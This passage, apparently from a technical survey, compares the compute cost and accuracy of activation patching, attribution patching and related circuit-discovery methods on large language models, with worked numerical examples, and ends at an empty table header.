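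Group patching can miss two components in the same block if their effects are opposite and cancel out. TracLLM has the same weakness on prompts. Group patching also assumes that component effects roughly add up, which fails when one component takes over after another stops working.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by predicting their results. Let n be a component's activation on the original prompt, n′ its activation on the altered prompt, and f(n) the target as a function of that one activation. The earlier layers stay as they were, and the later layers respond to the change. Activation patching measures

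effect = f(n′) − f(n).

Taylor's theorem expresses f near n as a straight line plus corrections:

f(n′) = f(n) + (n′ − n) · ∂f/∂n + terms in (n′ − n)² and higher powers.

Dropping the higher terms leaves

effect ≈ (n′ − n) · ∂f/∂n.

Suppose a head outputs 1.0 and 0.5 on the original prompt, and 0.6 and 0.9 on the altered one. If the gradient of the target is 2 for the first number and −1 for the second, the estimated effect is (−0.4 × 2) + (0.4 × −1) = −1.2, so patching this head should lower the target by about 1.2.

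A forward pass on the altered prompt gives n′ for every component, and a forward pass on the original prompt gives n. A backward pass on the original prompt gives ∂f/∂n for every component, and this gradient includes downstream effects, just as a patched run does. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every component.

The remaining work is a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition for each number in each activation. A head in the example produces 128 numbers per position, so all 2.56 million head activations need about 10⁹ operations. A forward pass takes more than 40,000 times as many. Neurons at single positions need about 4 × 10⁹ operations, which is also negligible. The number of components therefore hardly affects the total computation, which is about 3.1 forward passes for the example, or 0.13 seconds at an H100's peak speed.

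Nanda estimates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The model has one head per 64 units of width, or 1,200 heads in total, so the per-position sweep takes 120,000 passes on a 100-token prompt. Nanda counts the gradient method as four forward passes, using the rule from training that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, which gives a 30,000-fold speedup. The same comparison gives a 640,000-fold speedup for the running example, or about 830,000-fold if the program skips the weight gradients. Nanda calls the comparison somewhat unfair, since few researchers would run the full sweep without first patching in groups.

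When using gradients, testing both noising and denoising takes only one more backward pass than testing one of them. Both use the same two forward passes, but noising needs the gradient on the original prompt and denoising needs it on the altered prompt. With activation patching, testing the second direction takes another 1,024 forward passes.

The gradient method's advantage over patching shrinks as the number of targets grows, because each target needs its own backward pass, while the same patched runs can be reused for all of them. With the whole response as one target, the gradient method takes about 1/330 as much computation as patching the 1,024 heads. It takes about a ninth as much when each of the 100 response sentences is a target, and twice as much when each of the 2,000 response tokens is a target.

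Kramár and colleagues counted the passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including a patched run to confirm each one. On Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching needed fewer passes than exhaustive patching or patching in blocks, hierarchically or in random subsets. Its straight-line estimate is wrong for some components, most often the queries and keys of attention heads, so researchers still need exact runs to confirm its ranking.

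### Connections between components

A list of important heads doesn't show how they work together. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look the same when a researcher patches whole components. Component A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result. To distinguish them, the researcher patches the connection from A to B, so that B receives A's altered activation and every other component receives the original.

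Connections are far more numerous than components because any component can read the output of almost any earlier one. Alan Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts each feed-forward block as one component and gives each attention head separate inputs for its query, key and value. Each of those three inputs can receive the output of every head in every earlier layer. The example's 32 layers form 496 pairs, so connections between heads alone number

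496 pairs of layers × 32 heads × 32 heads × 3 inputs = 1,523,712.

Connections to and from the feed-forward blocks, the token embeddings and the final output bring the total to about 1.59 million. This agrees with Sun's figure of over 1.5 million for Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same dimensions. Gemma-2-9B has slightly more parameters but only about 720,000 connections, because the count grows with the square of the number of heads and it has 672 heads instead of 1,024.

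Patching one connection takes one forward pass, so patching every connection in the example would take 1.59 million passes, or about 19 hours at peak speed. Separating the connections by token position would raise the number of passes to 4 billion.

Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) uses such measurements to find a circuit. It starts with the whole network, measures the effect of each connection in turn and removes those that matter little for the task. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes ACDC as using one forward pass per connection. This implies that the number of passes grows with the square of the number of components, although the paper calls the growth exponential. Quadratic growth is still prohibitive for large models. Syed and colleagues found that testing every connection one by one took too much computation even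 for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and, by the same count, about 32,500 connections.

Their alternative, edge attribution patching, extends the gradient estimate to connections. The score for the connection from A to B is

score(A → B) = (change in A's output between the two prompts) · (gradient of the target at B's input).

The first factor depends only on A and the second only on B, so the same two forward passes and one backward pass supply both factors for every component. The program combines the factors in pairs, ranks the connections by the size of their scores, and keeps the top k as the circuit.

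Syed and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two tasks and worse on the third. That is a strong result for a method that needs three passes, but the models were small and the hand-made circuits are imperfect. On one task, Syed and colleagues got better results by running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the connections it kept. If the first step kept 5% of the example's connections, ACDC would have about 80,000 left to test, which would take about an hour instead of 19.

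### Where the pairs still cost something

Edge attribution patching needs a fixed number of passes, but its total cost still depends on the number of connections. Each score is a product of two lists as long as the model's width, summed over all token positions. For the example, that makes

1.59 million connections × 4,096 numbers × 2,500 positions × 2 operations = 3.3 × 10¹³,

or about three-quarters of a forward pass. The whole estimate therefore takes the equivalent of about 3.8 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues point out that this part grows with the square of the number of components and can exceed the cost of the passes themselves.

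With neurons as components, the pairs account for almost all of the computation. The example has 16,384 neurons in each layer, so each of the 496 pairs of layers has 268 million connections between neurons, 133 billion in all. Kramár and colleagues show how to reduce the computation for each connection to one multiplication per token by multiplying the relevant weight matrices together in advance. For a model with the example's dimensions, the resulting matrices would be 31 times as large as the feed-forward weights. Kramár and colleagues suggest looking for ways to compute only the largest scores.

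A variant by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov replaces the single gradient with integrated gradients. According to Sun, this takes a constant multiple of the compute for two forward passes and one backward pass. If the program moves the input from one prompt to the other in m steps, the same m steps cover all the connections. With five steps, the example would take about as much compute as 12 forward passes, plus the pairwise products. If the researcher instead moved each component's activation along its own path while keeping the others fixed, every component would need its own m steps.

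Fast estimates make it practical to compare many circuits. Sun mapped a separate circuit in Gemma-2-2B for each of 64 kinds of addition problem, such as adding a two-digit number to an eight-digit one. The circuits fell into roughly five families, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed the model's performance a lot. By Sun's count, the model has over 79,000 connections, so patching each one exactly for all 64 circuits would take about 5 million passes, even with only one prompt pair per circuit. Estimating the effects with edge attribution patching would take 128 forward and 64 backward passes.

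### From 8 to 70 billion parameters

A larger model needs more compute per pass and has more components to test. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads, five times as many as the example. With 70 billion parameters, it needs 8.75 times as much compute per pass, counting only the parameter term. An exhaustive sweep over heads therefore needs 5 × 8.75 ≈ 44 times as much compute, while the gradient estimate still takes three passes and needs about 9 times as much.

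| What the researcher tests | Passes, 8 billion parameters | Passes, 70 billion parameters | Growth in passes | Growth in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer | 32 | 80 | 2.5 times | 22 times |
| Each head | 1,024 | 5,120 | 5 times | 44 times |
| Each head at each position | 2.56 million | 12.8 million | 5 times | 44 times |
| Each connection | 1.59 million | 39.7 million | 25 times | 218 times |
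| All heads, by gradient | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward | None | 9 times |

Attention lowers these factors slightly, because the computation it requires grows only fivefold between the two models. For the example's 2,500 tokens, the sweep over heads takes 42 times as much computation, going from 45 seconds to 32 minutes of H100 time. The gradient estimate takes 8.4 times as much, going from 0.13 to 1.1 seconds. The sweep over connections goes from 19 hours to about 170 days. The larger model's weights take about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so each run on that model needs at least two H100s.

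Doubling a model's width increases compute more than doubling its depth. Doubling the number of layers doubles both the number of heads and the compute per pass, so the head sweep takes four times as much compute. Doubling the width also doubles the number of heads, if each head stays the same size, but it roughly quadruples the parameters, so the sweep takes about eight times as much. The gradient estimate takes twice as much compute when the depth doubles and about four times as much when the width doubles.

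The computation needed for edge attribution patching grows faster than that for the plain gradient estimate but more slowly than that for the sweeps. The larger model has 25 times as many connections, and each product involves lists twice as long, so the pairwise products take 50 times as much computation. They use as much as about 4.4 forward passes of the larger model, more than the three passes that supply the gradients and activations. The method's total computation grows about 17 times.

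Using many processors can reduce the difference in running time, but not in total computation. The patched runs in a sweep don't depend on one another, so a thousand processors could finish the 12.8 million runs in the table in a thousandth of the time one processor would take. ACDC is harder to speed up this way because the connections it has removed affect later measurements.

### Testing written explanations with patches

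Activation patching can also test whether a written explanation matches the computation behind an answer. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) adapts the idea behind CC-SHAP, which compares how much each prompt token contributed to the answer and to the explanation. The paper's measure, Causal Faithfulness, makes the same comparison for every layer at every token.

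The tester first edits the question so that a different answer becomes right. For example, "What kind of parents make the happiest child?" becomes a question about "action" instead of "parents". After running the model on both versions, the program reruns the edited version once for each token and layer, each time restoring the activation from the original question, and records how far the probability of the original answer recovers. It does the same for the explanation, averaging over the explanation's tokens. The score is the cosine similarity between the two resulting grids. It is close to 1 if restoring the same activations brings back both the answer and the explanation.

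Yeo and colleagues count T × L forward passes, where L is the number of layers and T is the number of prompt tokens from the edit onwards. If the edit comes at the start of the prompt, the running example needs 500 × 32 = 16,000 passes, or about 12 minutes at an H100's peak speed. Starting each run at the patched layer would roughly halve that time. The count assumes that one run scores both the answer and the explanation, which is possible because the explanation follows the answer in the same text. Separate runs would double the count to 32,000 passes.

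The choice of edit also affects the number of passes. Earlier, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the prompt's embeddings and averaged over 10 noise samples per patch, which would take 160,000 passes here. Replacing words needs only one pass per patch, but the replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original, and the test can't show anything about tokens before the edit.

The number of passes that Causal Faithfulness needs grows with the number of tokens multiplied by the number of layers. In the example, CC-SHAP needs 2,002 passes, an eighth as many. Yeo and colleagues say that Causal Faithfulness, their test, needs far fewer passes than CC-SHAP for small models, because the number CC-SHAP needs grows with the number of tokens. Their claim would hold if CC-SHAP ran the model separately for each token of the explanation.

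They also argue that patching gives more reliable scores than masking, because masked prompts are unlike anything in the model's training data. In one check, Gemma-2-2B classified statements as illogical or not, and the researchers counted how often each method gave the edited words more weight than the rest. Patching did so for both the original and the edited statement in nearly 95% of cases, while SHAP did so for both in only half. This check favours patching, though, because the two runs initially differ only at the edited words, so restoring any other token in the early layers has little or no effect.

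The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 scored higher than the base versions on all three datasets and at all three model sizes. Yeo and colleagues also restored a window of about 10 neighbouring layers at once, and no score changed by more than 0.04. A tester might therefore get a similar result from four separate blocks of layers, which would take 2,000 passes instead of 16,000. However, the study centred a window on each layer in turn, so its results don't show whether separate blocks would give similar scores.

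Using gradients could reduce the computation much further. The answer and the explanation are separate targets, so attribution patching would need two forward and two backward passes, about as much computation as four forward passes. But Causal Faithfulness replaces a layer's entire output at a given token, and Nanda found that attribution patching's linear approximation is poor for activations that large.

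## When does the gradient estimate fail, and what does repairing it cost?

Attribution patching scores every component in the running example using about 3.1 forward passes of compute, but some scores are wrong because it approximates the rest of the network as linear. A researcher can catch a score that is too high with one patched run, but has no reason to patch a component whose score is far too low, and so never learns that it mattered. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrated on underestimates and found two common causes.

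### Saturated attention

An attention head uses a softmax to turn the scores from comparing queries with keys into positive weights that add up to one. When one token's score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1 and hardly responds to small changes in the score. The gradient is then almost zero, even if a large change would move the weight a lot.

Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens, and on the original prompt the first token's score is higher by 8. The first token's attention weight is then 0.9997, and the gradient of that weight is about 0.000335 per unit of score. Patching in the first token's key from the altered prompt lowers its score by 9, to 1 below the other token's. The gradient estimate of the drop in weight is 9 × 0.000335 = 0.003, but the weight actually drops by 0.73, to 0.27. If the target moves by 4 for each unit of weight, the true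 effect of the patch is −2.9 and the estimate is −0.012.

The repair recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, takes the actual change in the attention weights, and multiplies it by the gradient of the target with respect to those weights. In the example this gives −0.73 × 4 = −2.9. The estimate still uses a linear approximation for everything after the softmax, but it no longer uses one for the softmax itself, where the approximation is worst.

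A naive version would recompute every query's weights once for each key, so its computation would grow with the cube of the text length. Kramár and colleagues found a way to handle all the keys with no more computation than attention uses in one forward pass. The queries take about the same amount, so the whole repair takes less than two forward passes. In the running example, attention is only about 8% of a pass, so the repair should add roughly 0.15 of a pass. The repair needs a gradient for every attention weight, so it is better to work through one layer at a time than to store all the gradients at once.

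### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the target directly and indirectly, through later layers that read its output. If the two effects have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes, a small error in estimating one of them can reduce the estimated total effect to near zero.

Suppose a head's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect, through one later layer, is −0.90, so patching the head changes the target by 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.999, an error of 11%, the estimated total is 0.001, a hundredth of the true effect.

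Kramár and colleagues' repair, GradDrop, recomputes the gradient once per layer, each time with that layer's contribution set to zero. In this example, dropping the later layer removes the indirect effect and gives an estimate of 1.00. GradDrop then adds the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because dropping the head's own layer always gives zero. With 32 layers, the result is (1.00 + 30 × 0.001) / 31 = 0.033. This is only a third of the true effect, but it is 33 times the original estimate and probably ranks the head high enough for someone to check it.

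In the Pythia-12B tests, the neurons that GradDrop recovered fit this explanation reasonably well. Two of the three worst cases had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, while the median ratio for neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third had no direct effect, so its cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

GradDrop needs no extra forward passes, but it takes one backward pass per layer, so the number of passes grows with depth. Reusing gradients roughly halves the computation. Dropping layer 10, for example, changes the gradients only in layers 1 to 10, so the backward pass can start at layer 10 with the gradients already computed for later layers. For a model with L layers, the total is equivalent to (L + 1)/2 full backward passes.

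| | 8 billion parameters, 32 layers | 70 billion parameters, 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Backward passes, one per layer | 32 | 80 |
| Backward passes with reuse | 16.5 | 40.5 |
| Growth in computation, with reuse | 1 | About 20 times |

With reuse, GradDrop adds about 18 forward passes' worth of computation in the running example. That is six times the computation of the original estimate but far less than the 1,024 runs of a full sweep over heads. Doubling the depth doubles both the number of passes and the computation in each, so the computation quadruples.

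A researcher who averages over many prompt pairs can often leave GradDrop out. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair, so a component hidden on one pair usually shows up on others. Kramár and colleagues recommend both repairs for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend the attention repair alone for heads and the plain estimate for neurons. With 120 pairs, as in their test on names, GradDrop would take the equivalent of more than 2,000 forward passes in the running example.

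### The cost of finding the top components

Because patched runs can correct overestimates, Kramár and colleagues judge a method by the compute needed to find and verify the K components with the largest true effects. This includes computing the estimates, then patching components one at a time from the top of the estimated ranking until all K have been patched. A perfect ranking would need exactly K patched runs.

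This measure shows when a repair is worth the extra computation. Suppose a researcher wants the 20 most important heads. If the plain estimate puts all 20 among its first 25, the total is 3.1 + 25, or about 28 forward passes. Adding both repairs would raise the total to about 46 for no benefit. But if the plain estimate ranks one of the 20 heads 400th, the total is about 403 passes. If the repairs move that head up to 40th, the total drops to about 61.

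In Kramár and colleagues' comparison on Pythia models, the plain gradient estimate outperformed exhaustive patching and patching in groups, and the attention repair widened its lead. Most of these tests used one pair of closely matched prompts, such as a line giving Barcelona's country and the same line for Beijing. Such pairs might favor a method that assumes small changes, so the researchers also tried two unrelated passages of ordinary text and found the estimate only somewhat less effective. When they required only 90% of the top components instead of all of them, the extra computation needed to find the missed ones largely disappeared, so few components were seriously underestimated.

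GradDrop's results on this measure were mixed. The extra computation it needs at the start made it look worse when averaged over different values of K, but it helped find some components that the other versions ranked very low.

### Bounding what the estimate missed

Measuring the verification cost requires the true ranking of components. Someone studying a new behaviour doesn't know that ranking, so they can't tell whether an important component remains further down the list. Patching all the remaining components would settle this, but attribution patching was meant to avoid that computation.

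Kramár and colleagues instead patch random subsets of components, many at a time. They estimate each component's effect as the average effect of the subsets that include it minus the average effect of those that don't. If runs that patch a particular neuron lower the target by 1.3 on average and the others lower it by 0.9, the neuron's own effect is about −0.4. Every run contributes to the estimate for every component, so the number of runs needed depends more on the desired precision than on the number of components.

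A statistical test then uses the averages to set an upper limit, at 90%, 99% or 99.9% confidence, on the largest effect outside the verified list. In one experiment on a single prompt pair, the check found the largest missed component fairly early. In another, with many prompt pairs and no large missed component, the limit kept tightening with more runs, and the check took far fewer runs than verifying 1,024 components on every pair.

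Like patching in groups, this check assumes that effects roughly add up, so the limit can mislead when they don't.

### Large changes and coarse components

The gradient estimate is a linear approximation, so it is least accurate when the patch changes an activation a lot. Larger components usually change more. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimate with exact patching for several kinds of component in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In Pythia-410M, the median error was about 4% for attention heads and 45% for the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

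The error also depends on where the researchers patch. For neurons in the same model, the median error was 35% when they patched the input to the activation function, the curved function that determines how strongly a neuron responds. It was 4% when they patched the output, because the linear estimate then doesn't have to approximate that curve. Kramár and colleagues patched the outputs for this reason.

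Kramár and colleagues point out that there are few coarse components, so a researcher can patch each one exactly. This works for whole layers, but not for every layer at every token of a long prompt. For that case, they suggest patching in blocks or random subsets, and they leave open whether a gradient method could help.

Their other defence is that the estimate only has to produce a good ranking, because verification measures the true effect sizes. Zhang and Wang's results support this for some tasks but not others. On sentences where the model must supply the right name, the five heads that attribution patching ranked highest included, on average, 88% of GPT-2's true top five and 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's. On factual questions, where the researchers replaced one token with a random one, the share was 46% for Llama-3.1-8B and 31% for Pythia-410M. A researcher could still find the missing heads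 by verifying further down the list, but most of the heads in a shortlist of five would be wrong.

### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a different multiplier, without adding passes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes this multiplier from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs layer by layer. The method holds certain quantities constant during the backward pass, so each nonlinear operation acts like multiplication by a fixed number.

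GELU, a common activation function, shows the difference. It multiplies its input x by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = −0.75 the factor is 0.227, but the gradient is only 0.0008 because the curve is almost at its lowest point. If patching raises x to 1, the output rises by 1.01, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.001. Relevance patching holds the factor constant and predicts 0.227 × 1.75 = 0.40, which is still too low but no longer makes the neuron look irrelevant.

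Similar rules hold constant the attention weights and the scaling factor of the normalisation steps, which keep activations to a standard size. Nanda had already recommended treating normalisation this way for attribution patching on large components.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of sentences about names, in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. Relevance patching agreed better with the exact results. It improved most on feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, the coarse components where the gradient estimate is least accurate. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

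Relevance patching takes the same number of passes as attribution patching, so the improvement adds almost no compute. But the correlation shows only that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, not that their sizes are right, and the comparison covers a single task. If the attention weights are held constant, the method also assigns no credit through the queries and keys that set them. A component then gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, and the queries and keys whose estimates are corrected by Kramár and colleagues' attention repair would score zero.

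### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang keep the gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in the activation and g is the gradient, the corrected estimate is

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which records how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. One head in the running example has 128 numbers at each of 2,500 positions, so its Hessian would have about 10¹¹ entries. The program never builds it. It computes the gradient with one backward pass, multiplies it by δ to get a single number, and differentiates that number with a second backward pass. The result is the product Hδ, which is all the formula needs.

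The extra term improves the estimate for moderate changes but can worsen it for large ones. Suppose the target is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is an activation that starts at 0. This function rises steeply and then flattens.

| Patch moves x to | True effect | Gradient only | With the second-order term | Second-order term in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3.00 | −1.50 | 0.88 |

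For the larger patch, the single correction overshoots and gets the sign wrong. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the change into K equal steps and apply the correction at each. The upper limit on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
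|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a later year | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Backward passes per head | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The correction works well on most of these tasks but barely helps on the factual ones. In separate tests covering all heads, the correction cut the median error by 72% to 90%. However, that median mostly reflects heads with small effects, and the five heads with the largest effects matter more for identifying a circuit.

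Some of the remaining error may not come from curvature. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients on one head at a time, which should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On the names task with Pythia-410M, the method's error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. If more steps don't reduce the error, something other than curvature between the two activations must be causing it.

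One head in GPT-2, which detects repeated words, has the seventh-largest effect on the names task, at 0.765. Attribution patching gave an estimate of 0.174, which ranked it 27th. The corrected estimate of 0.404 ranked it 12th.

### What the second-order term costs

Zhang and Wang give two very different figures for the compute the correction needs. Their comparisons count two backward passes per head, or ten if the correction uses five steps. Elsewhere they describe a joint computation that corrects all the components with one more backward pass than attribution patching.

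The joint computation generally gives a different result because it multiplies the Hessian by the changes in all the heads at once, so the number for each head includes its interactions with the others. If head A's own term, δᵀHδ, is 0.2 and its interaction with head B is −0.5, the joint result for A is −0.3, but the correct term for patching A alone is 0.2. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that in Qwen3-8B, a head's interactions were typically about 6 times as large as its own curvature term with 32 heads, and 77 times as large with all 1,152.

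The running times are consistent with the count per head. Zhang and Wang's one-step corrections took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task on models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. They used at most 200 prompts for any of these tasks, so even the shortest time works out to at least 43 GPU-seconds per prompt, far longer than two backward passes over a short sentence take.

Correcting all 1,024 heads in the running example, at two backward passes per head, would take about as much compute as 2,200 forward passes. Patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward passes, about half as much compute as the correction that approximates it. Running integrated gradients on one head at a time takes more compute than either method. Zhang and Wang put it at about 25 GPU-days per task for Llama-3.1-8B.

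A reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate, can help researchers choose which heads to patch exactly. For the GPT-2 head it is (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The score has also been proposed as a way to save computation by correcting only the flagged heads, but computing it already requires the second-order term, and adding the correction after that takes almost no further computation.

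Zhang and Wang also report that their second-order correction beat Kramár and colleagues' repairs on Pythia-410M. For heads, median error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% with the repairs and to 1.0% with the correction. For neurons patched before the activation function, it fell from 35.2% to 33.8% with the repairs and to 11.7% with the correction. However, Zhang and Wang had to write their own version of the repairs. They describe its gradient-dropping step as suppressing components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues published a layer-by-layer procedure, so the comparison may not be fair to the original.

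### Calibrating with a few exact patches

In October, Zhang and colleagues instead used exact patches to correct the gradient estimates. Patching a component gives its true effect, and therefore the error in its estimate. If the errors follow a pattern, a few patches can correct the estimates for unpatched components.

In a small demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, the errors tended to have the same sign, and a component with a large error on one set of prompts also had a large error on another.

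For a single prompt, the Guided-AP method runs 256 exact patches on the neurons in each layer. It uses 64 of them on a sample drawn evenly from neurons with small, medium and large estimates, then adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every neuron it didn't patch. It uses the other 192 on the neurons with the largest estimates.

The median protects the correction from the few neurons with very large errors. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median is 0.02, which is close to most of them. Shifting by the mean, 0.096, would make most estimates worse. The sample also has to be representative. Taking the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead raised total error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it in one.

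The comparison between the method and the other repairs covers three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. The reported error is the sum of the errors divided by the sum of the true effects, and times are in seconds per layer.

| Method | Names: error | Names: seconds | Facts: error | Facts: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Verifying the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
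| Kramár and colleagues' repairs, then verification | 1.29% | 3.5 | 1.72% | 2.7 |
| Second-order term, 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Second-order term in five steps, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 | 1.76% | 169 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 125 | 0 | 53 |

Here, patching the neurons with the largest estimates was more accurate than the second-order correction and at least seven times faster. The five-step version of the correction took longer than patching every neuron in the layer. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches. The patches ran in batches of 16 while the products ran one at a time, so batching may explain much of that ratio.

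Given the same amount of time, Guided-AP had a lower average error than verification alone, by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. On Qwen3-32B, 256 patches cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. The errors are small enough for numerical precision to matter. When the researchers rescored the same estimates against higher-precision measurements, the reduction on Gemma was 10% to 23%.

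Guided-AP improves the sizes of the estimates more than the ranking. Verification alone already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so a researcher who only wants a short list gains little from Guided-AP. The advantage also varies with the task. To bring the error on names below 1%, verification alone took 16.4 seconds per layer and Guided-AP took 2.1. On a grammar task, verification alone reached the same target with 32 patches in 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.3. On the factual task, Guided-AP's error stopped at 1.2%, above the target.

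In the running example, 256 patches for each of 32 layers require 8,192 runs. If each run starts at the patched layer, they take about 3 minutes at an H100's peak speed, compared with about 3 hours to patch all the neurons. The number of runs grows with the number of layers but not with the number of neurons in each layer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried carrying corrections from one set of prompts to another. They made 1,600 exact patches on attention heads over 50 prompts, calculated the average error for each patched head, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts, with no further patching. On factual questions, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Using the 1,600 measurements directly as the heads' average effects was 6 to 15 times worse, so the patches were more useful for correcting the estimates than for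 replacing them.

A transferred correction helps only if it has the same sign as the new error and is less than twice the error's size. If a head's true average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 reduces the error to 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 increases it to 0.15. On the names task, the correction raised Qwen2.5-7B's error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the choice of patches, which were used on heads with large estimates on particular prompts, where the errors may differ from the head's average.

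## What does it cost to check an attribution or a circuit once it exists?

Exact patching verifies components one at a time, but a token ranking or a circuit implies that certain parts together account for an output and the rest hardly matter. Researchers usually check this by removing parts and rerunning the model, so an attribution computed in a few passes can take many more to check. Wei and colleagues report that checking their attributions took more compute than running any of the attribution methods they compared.

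### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, a researcher masks the highest-ranked prompt tokens, scores the original response again, masks the next group, and continues until no ranked tokens are left. If the ranking is good, the response's probability falls early. Liang and colleagues use 20 steps and rescale the results so that the full prompt scores 1 and the fully masked prompt scores 0:

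height after step k = (Fₖ − F_masked) / (F_full − F_masked)

F is the log-probability of the response. If F is −400 for the full prompt, −900 for the masked one and −650 after the first step, the curve's height after that step is 0.5. The area under the curve scores the ranking, and lower is better. A steady fall gives an area of 0.5, while a complete drop at the first step gives 0.025.

Liang and colleagues also replace any rise in the curve with the lowest value so far. If masking a token makes the response more likely, the curve stays flat, so the area doesn't show that the ranking put an opposing token among the supporting ones.

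An insertion curve reverses the procedure. The researcher starts from the fully masked prompt and restores the tokens in ranked order. A good ranking makes the probability rise early, so a higher area under the curve is better. The two curves can give conflicting results. If a prompt states a fact twice and the ranking puts only one copy near the top, masking that copy changes little, but restoring it alone may be enough to bring the response back.

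Each point on a deletion or insertion curve takes one forward pass. Twenty deletion steps give 21 scores, counting the unmasked prompt. DeltaTrace's attribution already computes the first and last scores, so the deletion curve adds 19 passes to an attribution that took the equivalent of about three. An insertion curve would add another 19.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For a highlight explanation, which names a set of important tokens, two numbers can replace the curves. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the answer's probability when the researcher removes the highlighted tokens, and sufficiency is the drop when the researcher keeps only those tokens. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

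Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on the full prompt, 0.30 without the highlighted tokens and 0.85 with only those tokens. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85). Each measure takes one altered run, and both use the same original run. If the explanation scores tokens instead of selecting a fixed set, the researcher has to choose how many count as highlighted, and often averages over several cut-offs. Five cut-offs take 10 altered runs.

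The passes multiply when there is more than one target, because each target has its own ranking and the researcher has to remove different parts for each:

passes = cut-offs × targets × methods compared

Each run in a check tests only one target, unlike the removals that compute AttriCoT's scores. The pass that removes the five most important causes of sentence 40 is not useful for checking sentence 41, whose five most important causes are probably different.

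### Checking every sentence of a response

AttriCoT takes 120 passes to score the running example. To check the scores, Wei and colleagues draw a separate curve for each response unit. They remove its highest-ranked earlier unit, then the top two, and continue up to 20% of the units before it, measuring how far its log-probability falls. Response unit t has S + t − 1 units before it, where S is the number of prompt units, so the number of passes for T response units is

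0.2 × [S + (S + 1) + … + (S + T − 1)].

With S = 20 and T = 100, the bracket adds up to 6,950 and the check takes about 1,390 passes, nearly 12 times as many as the attribution. The number of passes grows in proportion to T(S + T), or roughly with the square of the response's length when the response is much longer than the prompt. The passes also get longer, so the number of tokens grows even faster. Wei and colleagues therefore limited responses to 100 reasoning units, merging neighbouring steps in longer ones. The token counts below assume each pass stops at the end of the unit under test.

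| Response | Passes to attribute | Passes to check | Tokens to attribute | Tokens to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
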